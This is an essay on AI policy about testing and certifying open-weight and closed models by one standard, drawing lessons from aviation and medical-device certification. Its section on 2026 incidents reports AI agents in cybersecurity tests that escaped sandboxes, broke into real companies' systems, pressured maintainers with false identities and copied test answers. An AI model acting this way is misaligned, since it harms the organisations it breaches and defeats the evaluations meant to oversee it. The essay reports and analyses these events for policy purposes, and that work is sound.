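# Testing and certifying AI models by one standard, whether or not their weights are published

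## Open model weights, and what it means to test, audit or certify a model

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers can send it requests but cannot download it. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their strongest models, as do Mistral in France and several American firms.

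Open-weight and closed models can both now do things that worry governments, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and lawmakers have to choose whether the law should treat them differently. An open-release policy is any rule that depends on whether a model's weights are published. It may restrict open-weight models, permit them, or exempt them from duties that apply to closed models. A release-neutral rule applies to both kinds of model. The usual release-neutral proposal is a written safety standard for every sufficiently capable model, with independent testers to check that models meet it. Its vocabulary (audit, certification, accreditation) comes from older industries.

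### What publishing the weights changes

A model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. The numbers store what the model has learned, so whoever has the file containing them has, for most purposes, the model. The file for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, holds 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It fits on an ordinary external hard disk, but running the model takes far more hardware, which a user can rent from a cloud provider.

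In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, examined the consequences of publishing a model's weights. One is that other people can change the model, commonly by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short extra round of training on new data. Fine-tuning takes much less money and skill than building a model from scratch. Users can fine-tune a model to work better in a neglected language, or to stop refusing requests for malware. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent model by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, at a few thousand dollars of computing. Safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that scans each request, don't need to be removed, because a user who runs the downloaded file can leave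 them off. Closed models are vulnerable too, because users can trick them with crafted prompts ("jailbreaks") and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. But NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

After publishing the weights, the developer also cannot track the model or take it back. A hosting site can delete the file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. Mistral published Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system built so that no single party controls it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because a release in one country spreads worldwide and no one can reverse it.

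Users can also run the model in private. A hospital or bank may want this because its records never leave its own machines. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, wanted this too after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that safety guardrails on closed models hindered the company's analysis of the attack because its requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware. Criminals get the same privacy, and no developer can notice the misuse and close their accounts.

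Openness comes in degrees. A developer can publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. It can also give the weights to vetted researchers some months before releasing them to the public, which NTIA calls a staged release.

### Restrict, exempt, or permit and watch

There are roughly three kinds of policy on open release, and the most direct restricts publication of the weights. In the chapter that opens with *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA listed forms this could take: a ban on wide distribution, export controls, mandatory staged release, or a requirement that an agency approve the terms of use before release. Restriction might keep a model trained on biological data away from someone who wants a weapon. It also shuts out researchers who would examine the model, and it achieves little if other countries keep publishing weights.

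A government can instead exempt open-weight models from duties that it places on closed ones. The European Union does some of this through the open-source exemptions in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, according to the trade publication PPC Land. NTIA's closest option was to "accept or promote openness", which ranged from leaving the matter to industry to actively supporting openness through subsidies and government purchasing.

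The remaining option is to permit publication and monitor the risks, which NTIA chose in July 2024 after a request from President Biden and 332 public comments. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds to what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. NTIA's *Recommendations* told the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act when a model crossed one, if necessary by limiting access or requiring a licence before release. NTIA also wanted audits of the leading closed models, partly because their current capabilities are a good guide to what open-weight models will do later. It called the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open-weight models the "policymaking runway",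 after which a restriction comes too late.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by only four to seven months, depending on the measure. Uren adds that the open-weight models it compared dated from April, and that Kimi K3 looked like a significant advance on them. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American developer rated Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building complete cyberattack tools as a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its comparison deserves some caution, but the US standards agency NIST also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

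Government monitoring has been less steady. According to PPC Land, President Trump abolished the government's pre-release safety review early in 2025 and signed an order reviving it in June 2026. The voluntary framework that followed invites developers to submit closed models but excludes open ones. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the text expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. US policy on American open-weight models has therefore moved from NTIA's position toward exemption, although government testers still examine some open-weight models on their own initiative.

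### From a standard to a licence

Holding all models to a common standard takes audits and certification as well as tests. Electric kettles illustrate how these fit together. A committee writes the standard, which says that a kettle must not give anyone a shock and must survive boiling dry without starting a fire. A laboratory tests a sample by boiling it dry and measuring what happens. An auditor visits the factory, examines its records, and checks that the kettles leaving the line match the sample and that the maker's claims are true. A certification body reviews the results and issues a certificate, a formal statement that the kettle meets the standard, and the maker prints the body's mark on the base.

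An accreditation body, often a national one with government backing, checks whether the laboratory and the certifier are competent and independent. Testing, certification and accreditation all differ from licensing, in which a public authority permits something otherwise unlawful. A pub needs a licence to sell beer, for example, but a kettle maker does not normally need one to sell kettles. The distinction is less clear where a law forbids the sale of uncertified goods, because a private certifier then decides who may enter the market.

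For AI, the weakest step is the first one, setting the standard. A standard might require that, after a determined attempt to remove its refusals, a model still gives a novice no substantial help in making a dangerous virus. Few requirements that precise exist. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

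Tests are much further along. That same month, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability. They rated it significantly below other frontier models (those near the limit of current capability), as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The evaluation compared the model with its rivals, but deciding whether it was safe enough to publish also requires a standard.

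An audit of an AI developer is an outside examination, using non-public information, of whether the developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) used interchangeably, and proposed asking of any such exercise how specific its question is and how independent the examiner is. Specificity ranges from an open search for possible harms to a single measurement against a fixed requirement, and the specific end is the one suited to deciding who may enter a market. Independence ranges from a company assessing itself to outsiders choosing what to examine and publishing what they find. The two vary separately, so a developer can run a very precise test on itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, adds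 graded levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion warrants.

Accreditation for AI exists mostly in proposed legislation. Several recent US bills and laws provide for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would recognise as qualified to assess how developers control risk. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

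Governments have already imposed licensing on AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. China goes further, according to Just Security, by requiring any developer, foreign or domestic, to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it passes the state's content controls before offering it to the public.

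Open-weight models also come with a "licence" in another sense, meaning the developer's terms for using the weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a common open-source licence, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Such terms can forbid harmful uses, but they are hard to enforce and involve no regulator.

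### Certifying the model or certifying the company

A certificate can describe a product or the way an organisation works. The kettle's safety mark describes the product. Its maker may also hold a certificate under ISO 9001, an international quality management standard that covers how the factory keeps records, handles complaints and corrects mistakes. A factory can meet ISO 9001 and still consistently make badly designed kettles.

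Bogen makes much the same distinction for AI. Some people who call for audits want to know whether a company has set up the risk-management system that the EU's AI Act requires, while others want to know whether a system's outputs exceed a stated limit. These audits require different tools and skills, and passing one is little evidence of passing the other.

A product certificate for a model would have to name the version tested and the safeguards in place during the test. A certificate for the company would cover how it tests models, who can stop a release, and how it protects weights it intends to keep secret. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, are of this second kind.

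Publishing a model's weights changes how much a regulator can rely on certifying the product and how much on certifying the developer's procedures. The developer of a closed model can change the model or its filters at any time, so a product certificate goes out of date quickly and much depends on whether the company's procedures are sound. A published weights file never changes, so a certificate for it stays accurate. But anyone can make an altered copy that the certifier has never seen and that the developer's procedures do little to control. A regime that covers both kinds of model probably needs both kinds of certificate, relying on each to a different degree for open and closed models.

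### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on 27 July. The model came first, second or third in the independent rankings Uren collected, depending on the index, though Moonshot said it still trailed the most powerful proprietary models. It was also far cheaper than comparable American models.

*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026), citing unnamed people close to the discussions, describes four measures that US officials had considered against Chinese models in the previous year. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security officials considered a public warning. The White House considered letting US companies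 host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked all four, but Kimi K3 revived interest in acting against Chinese models.

In the week of 20 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". In his statement, Kratsios also defended open models and ordinary distillation, so the threat was to Chinese companies rather than to publishing model weights in general. Moonshot denied the charge, and Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain how well the model performed.

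The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signers asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They also asked policymakers to address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures, without restricting distillation in general. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

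The version that Nvidia posted had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI, which sell mainly closed models, did not sign at first but joined that weekend, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amazon and SpaceX also signed. Published counts differ because the list kept growing. PPC Land reported 77 signatories, Just Security 179, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 by 2 August.

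Anthropic did not sign. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He asked instead for three measures: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He added that the testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

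By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation or imposed a general ban, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Congress was considering narrower bills to keep Chinese models, and software built on them, out of federal agencies and the Defense Department. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation that compared the spread of Chinese models through American business to the earlier spread of Huawei's network equipment.

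## Should open and closed models face the same test?

Amodei's request for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The risk from a model depends on what it can do and on the safeguards around it, and the label "open" adds nothing further.
2. Testers can measure both capability and safeguards before release.
3. A third party can judge the results without serving one of the developer's competitors.
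4. A government can enforce the judgment however the developer releases the model.

If all four claims hold, a rule aimed at open weights is a crude substitute for testing models directly. Later sections examine measurement, the independence of testers, and enforcement. The claim about risk comes first because a common test makes little sense unless that claim is true.

### Whether the label "open" matters

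Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) makes an early version of the argument. The company thought the vast majority of AI systems at the time, perhaps all of them, were safe to publish, but it asked what should happen if a later model could be seriously misused. A developer that served the model from its own computers could add filters to block the misuse, or sell fine-tuning only to identified customers who had agreed not to train the model for that misuse. A developer that published the weights would have to train the model to refuse, in a way that other people's fine-tuning couldn't undo. The second developer has fewer safeguards to choose from, even though the model's capability is the same.

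This supports the premise, provided that "safeguards" covers everything a developer loses by publishing the weights: filters, monitoring, and the power to close accounts or withdraw the model. Openness then needs no separate entry in the risk calculation, because its effects are already counted under safeguards. It is still a good predictor of the result. Home insurers ask whether a house has a thatched roof because thatch burns, but they would not need to ask if they could cheaply measure how well each roof burned. If direct tests of AI models prove too expensive or unreliable, a rule about open weights could be justified in the same way as the insurers' question, so the first premise depends on the second.

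In some cases, though, whether a model is open or closed is a poor indicator of its risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but models that differ so much in size probably shouldn't be subject to the same rule. Keeping the weights private doesn't make a model safe, either. The signers of Microsoft's July letter point out that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

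A model can also go from closed to open between versions while barely changing otherwise. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that testing the first rigorously and excusing the second makes no sense. The US framework would do roughly that because it excludes open models, and Meta would have less control over the exempt version.

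### The incidents of 2026

Muse Spark 1.1 was also one of several models that took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests in 2026. All were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks on their own with software tools.

In the most serious case, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to measure their maximum capabilities (OpenAI, 2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to a research model it never meant to release and predicts that many other developers' models, including open ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities.

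Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the connection open. One older model carried on after realising that its target was real, while the newest stopped when it realised this. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

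A Meta model breached another company after Irregular made the same mistake, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). MacCarthy identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and adds that it altered the company's internal systems. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that none of the three developers had been watching such tests in real time (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026).

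The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had trouble in its testing. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to press a public software project to accept malicious code, which a human maintainer refused. AISI does not count the episode as an escape because it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

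The one open-weight model in the series was Kimi K3. The security firm Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills in an environment that the firm had accidentally left connected to the internet. Kimi K3 went online, found the test answers and copied them, as The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes. It did not break into anyone's systems.

Closed models have more recorded incidents, but the count is nearly useless for comparing them with open models, because nobody has run both under the same conditions and published the rates. The rates also depend heavily on how the test is set up. Anthropic found trouble in about 0.004% of the runs it reviewed and AISI in about 8%, a rate nearly two thousand times higher. The two organisations were not counting quite the same thing, but the gap is far too large to attribute to the models alone. Developers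 that search their records and disclose what they find will also appear to have more incidents than those that don't, and nobody reviews what private users do with a downloaded model.

The incidents show that a model can act outside its instructions even when its weights are private, but they are weaker evidence about the products customers use. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and AISI notes that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief, pointed out that anyone can download Kimi K3, which lacks such guardrails. On that view, the Kimi K3 incident may be the most relevant to the public, even though it was the mildest in the series. This fits the premise that capability and safeguards determine the risk, since open and closed models both misbehaved but differ in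 the safeguards between them and the public.

Any rule that applies only at release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which did its damage inside the company. OpenAI never planned to offer the model to anyone, with or without its weights.

### Three meanings of "the same test"

People who want the same test for open and closed models may mean that every developer should go through the same steps. They may mean that the same limit should apply to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. Or they may mean that the rule should cost a developer that publishes weights no more, in proportion to its business, than one that sells access.

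An example with invented numbers shows how these conflict. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests for help with a serious cyberattack, and the standard allows it to give usable help on at most ten.

| Form in which people get the model | Usable answers per 1,000 requests (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Served by the developer, behind filters and monitoring | 5 | Pass |
| Published weights, run without the filters | 100 | Fail |
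| Published weights, after a user has trained the refusals away | 580 | Fail |

The developer is allowed to sell access to this model but not to publish its weights. Testing both versions by the same procedure would have missed the difference. If the testers had sent all their requests through the developer's own service, the model would have passed both times, and the public would then have received weights that score 580. Removing every safeguard in both tests would have made it fail both times, even though the filters on the served version work. To hold both versions to the same limit, testers have to attack the filters on the served version and retrain the open one.

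Evaluators already face this choice. In the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, CAISI (2026) ran American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to compare capabilities, but it doesn't measure the closed models' residual risk, because the public versions have those safeguards switched on. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to holding open and closed models to the same limit while letting developers meet it in different ways. As Özcan and colleagues describe it, the code advises the same core safety measures for both. Because developers can hardly monitor a model after publishing it, the code steers open-weight developers toward safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

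The test's unequal commercial burden is a separate problem. Suppose the test costs $2 million, another invented figure. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that expects to earn $500 million from selling access, but 20% for a start-up that gives its weights away and expects $10 million from support contracts. Failure is also worse for the start-up, because the larger company can still sell its filtered service while the start-up may have no service to sell. A government could pay for the start-up's test and leave the safety limit alone. Loosening the limit for open models instead would also make the burdens more equal, but it would mean accepting more risk.

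The result in the table reflects a difference in risk rather than a bias towards closed development. A fair rule can affect some people more than others, as a ban on loud noise after midnight affects drummers more than flautists. In the example, publication leaves the public with more than a hundred times as many usable answers. The developer can respond by serving the model itself, publishing a weaker one, or finding safeguards that survive publication. Anthropic's July statement, written by Amodei, mentions research with the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules as one possibility.

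The comparison is only fair if testers treat the closed version just as harshly. More determined testers might trick the filters into letting 40 usable answers through, in which case the closed version would fail too. Somebody might also steal the weights. If the chance of theft were 2%, the average number of usable answers would be 0.02 × 580 + 0.98 × 5, or 16.5, which is over the limit. This calculation exaggerates the danger, since a thief might not share the file with everyone. But a standard that ignored theft and jailbreaks would favour closed developers while appearing neutral.

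Whoever sets the limit therefore has considerable commercial power. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "not an impartial actor", because it mainly developed proprietary systems, and that it lacked the legitimacy to decide what others could publish. It proposed that trusted third parties define a narrow set of serious misuses and test open and closed models for them. In the July 2026 statement, Amodei writes that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. His claim may well be true, but the 2024 admission is more useful for designing a regime because it gives a reason to keep Anthropic from writing the standard. The same caution applies to Nvidia and Microsoft on the other side, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Microsoft rents out the computers.

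### Risk compared with what already exists

The example sets an absolute limit of ten usable answers, regardless of what is available elsewhere. Many defenders of open models would rather judge a release by its marginal risk, as NTIA did. By that measure, publishing a model that repeats instructions for a crime makes little difference if a web search already turns them up. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit, had taken the same approach in its comments to NTIA (CDT, 2024). It thought the benefits of open models were likely to be substantial and called for more rigorous research into particular risks before lawmakers acted on speculation.

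Nothing in this approach is special to open models, since a regulator can equally ask what a new closed model adds.

A baseline that changes as new models are released is harder to defend. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous the model could become. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI was comparing itself with a moving target, under its own internal rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

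Every release that passes a marginal test becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last (an invented figure), the tenth could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded the series. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the date of the baseline, or by adding an absolute limit that applies regardless of the comparison.

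Regulators also have to choose what goes into the baseline. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, and 28.5 for the best American closed models. Kimi K3 therefore added a good deal if the baseline is GLM-5.2, but nothing if it includes the closed models as tested. However, the closed models were tested with their safeguards off, and most attackers can't use them that way. The fairest baseline would be what a determined attacker can extract from the closed models as their developers serve them, which these results do not measure.

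Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks on a simulated network. It completed the full exercise in one of ten attempts, which the testers took as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack.

### Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more

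Comparing a release with existing dangers still leaves out its benefits. Microsoft and the other signers of the July letter describe several. Startups and universities can build on an advanced model without paying to train one. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and competition lowers prices for models, chips and cloud services. Outside researchers can examine how a model behaves and develop better safeguards for it. In interviews with CDT, people who build products on AI models also complained that providers of closed models change them frequently, which makes it difficult to keep a product stable.

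Amodei accepts much of this, including the gains in access and customer control, but he disagrees with the signers about security. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that more people looking for flaws will find and fix more of them. Their best example is Hugging Face, which had to use an open-weight model when a closed model's guardrails hindered its response to the break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement for OpenAI's July post about the incident that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere."

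Closed developers can also help defenders by giving vetted organisations less restricted access. OpenAI put Hugging Face into such a programme after the incident. Access would have been more useful beforehand, and it leaves the defender dependent on the developer's permission.

Amodei offers biology as a counterexample. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a virus able to cause a pandemic. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing Covid-19 vaccines. In Anthropic's statement, he says attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more, though he does not claim they always do. He wants rigorous testing before release to find out which side would benefit more.

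Both sides could be right about their own examples. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before the public can get it. This difference is a reason to set separate limits for cyber and biological risks, with the stricter limit on biological risks.

Testing before release probably can't settle the dispute, though. Testers can measure how well a model finds flaws and how well it repairs them, but not how long a hospital will take to install a repair or how many would-be attackers have no other source of help. Someone has to estimate those things from evidence outside the laboratory, and the limit in the standard will depend on the estimates.

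### Exempting open models, or releasing them in stages

The independent researcher Burak Oktenli defends the American exemption for open models in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a single test cannot suit both open and closed models. The developer of a closed model controls the model, its safeguards and the timing of its release, so a reviewer has something definite to examine. Once an open model's weights are published, other people produce thousands of variants, and a test of the original could be obsolete within days while still making the model look officially approved. Oktenli also expects mandatory testing to turn into licensing and to favour large companies that can absorb the cost.

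He would concentrate government testing on systems in use, including the tools and permissions that people give them. A model stored in a repository can't do anything until someone connects it to a live network. He would encourage developers to publish reproducible evaluations of the weights themselves, along with a digital fingerprint that identifies the exact file.

Oktenli is right that the original test goes out of date, but this is mainly an objection to using an identical procedure for open and closed models. Testers can try to modify a model before release and judge it partly by the results. Testing systems already in use is valuable for a bank or a power company, which would cooperate. Criminals will not submit their systems for testing, so the only chance to examine the model they use is before its publication. Oktenli ends by proposing that capability should trigger scrutiny, which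 is close to the principle behind a common standard.

MacCarthy rejects a related argument for exempting open models, that safety requirements are pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave the safeguards out. The comparison slightly favors open models, since the developer of a closed model may notice the attempt and stop it. This difference doesn't undermine his more general point that any reason the government has to supervise the risks of closed models is also a reason to supervise those of open ones.

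Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. A developer would have to show more evidence of safety as its models became more capable, and could publish the weights only if there were credible evidence that it could mitigate the risks. They suggest that the weights of the most advanced models might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

Under such a scheme, the model in the invented example would receive a certificate for one form of release instead of a single verdict. The developer could sell access to it immediately and might give the weights to a few vetted hospitals or laboratories. It could publish the weights later if a new safeguard survived retraining, or if defences outside the model had improved enough to justify a looser limit. Sharing the weights with vetted recipients is the fragile option, because any one of them could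 make the weights public by leaking the file.

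## How certification has worked in aviation, medical devices, cars and nuclear power

No country has yet held AI models to a common safety standard for long enough to show whether doing so reduces harm. Other industries have decades of experience with outside checks, but nobody has tested their effect in a controlled experiment. The evidence consists of long-term trends, comparisons between countries, and official inquiries into disasters. The inquiries provide the best evidence of how certification fails, though they are poor evidence of how much harm it prevents.

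### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes the three kinds of approval a new airliner needs from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate covers the design. To get one, the manufacturer supplies engineering data and test results showing that the design meets the regulations. A production certificate covers the factory, and each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. If a design has a novel feature that no existing rule covers, the FAA can write special conditions for it. After delivery, airlines and repair stations must report serious defects, and the FAA can order every operator to inspect, repair or replace a part.

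By 2019, only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Worldwide, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of NASA experts and regulators from ten jurisdictions, credits much of this safety record to the FAA's certification process. That is plausible, but pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation improved over the same decades, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of certification.

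The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees, called designees, to do most of the checking and to decide on its behalf whether much of their employer's design complies with the rules. In many cases designees do more than 90% of the certification work, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 designees.

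The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aeroplane that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed the aeroplane meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aeroplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aeroplane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

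People at Boeing had known about parts of the problem for years. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the designees agreed. The House staff found no evidence that any designee told the FAA about the plan or the simulator result. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash.

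The inquiries disagree about how far delegation itself was to blame. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and had come under Boeing's influence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and judged that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved, which the FAA had not done with MCAS. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing's arrangements did not make the designees independent enough. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the designees who answered had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

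The regulators' panel and the watchdog both found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure. This should worry people designing AI tests more than a violation would have. The rules let a manufacturer reassess only the parts of an old design that it had changed and any parts those changes affected. This worked for separate changes but handled their combined effects badly. Boeing never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete system, and did not update some of the safety documents as the software changed. The panel warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. An AI developer could have the same problem if it added a longer memory, then web access, then permission to make payments, and had each addition checked separately.

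The reform law, U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Manufacturers must run a formal system for managing safety risks, with a confidential channel for employees to report hazards. They must also let pilots and airlines report back, so that the company learns if its design assumptions are wrong. The law set up a 24-member expert panel that can enter manufacturers' premises, read unredacted records and interview staff. After considering the panel's findings, the FAA may limit, suspend or end a company's delegated powers. Congress also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Cantwell, the FAA may not delegate checks on critical features such as flight controls until it has verified the assumptions about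 how people will react. The FAA must also approve each designee itself. Putting undue pressure on designees is now illegal, Elias notes.

These provisions match what the inquiries found, but there is little evidence yet that they prevent accidents. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists its recommendation to update the rule on changed designs as open. In February 2024 the expert panel reported that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against designees. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the factory had left out the bolts that held it, which no check of the design would have caught. The testing that returned the MAX to service is also in some doubt, because Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

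### Medical devices on two sides of the Atlantic

In aviation, a public regulator issues the certificate even when the manufacturer's staff do the checking. Europe delegated more for medical devices, letting private companies make the certification decision. As of 2013, according to *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices*, for-profit "notified bodies" certified devices against European directives under the supervision of national authorities, and the EU had no central regulator for devices. A manufacturer that satisfied one notified body could apply the CE mark and sell throughout the EU. In the United States, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve a device. For the riskiest new devices, it usually wants clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

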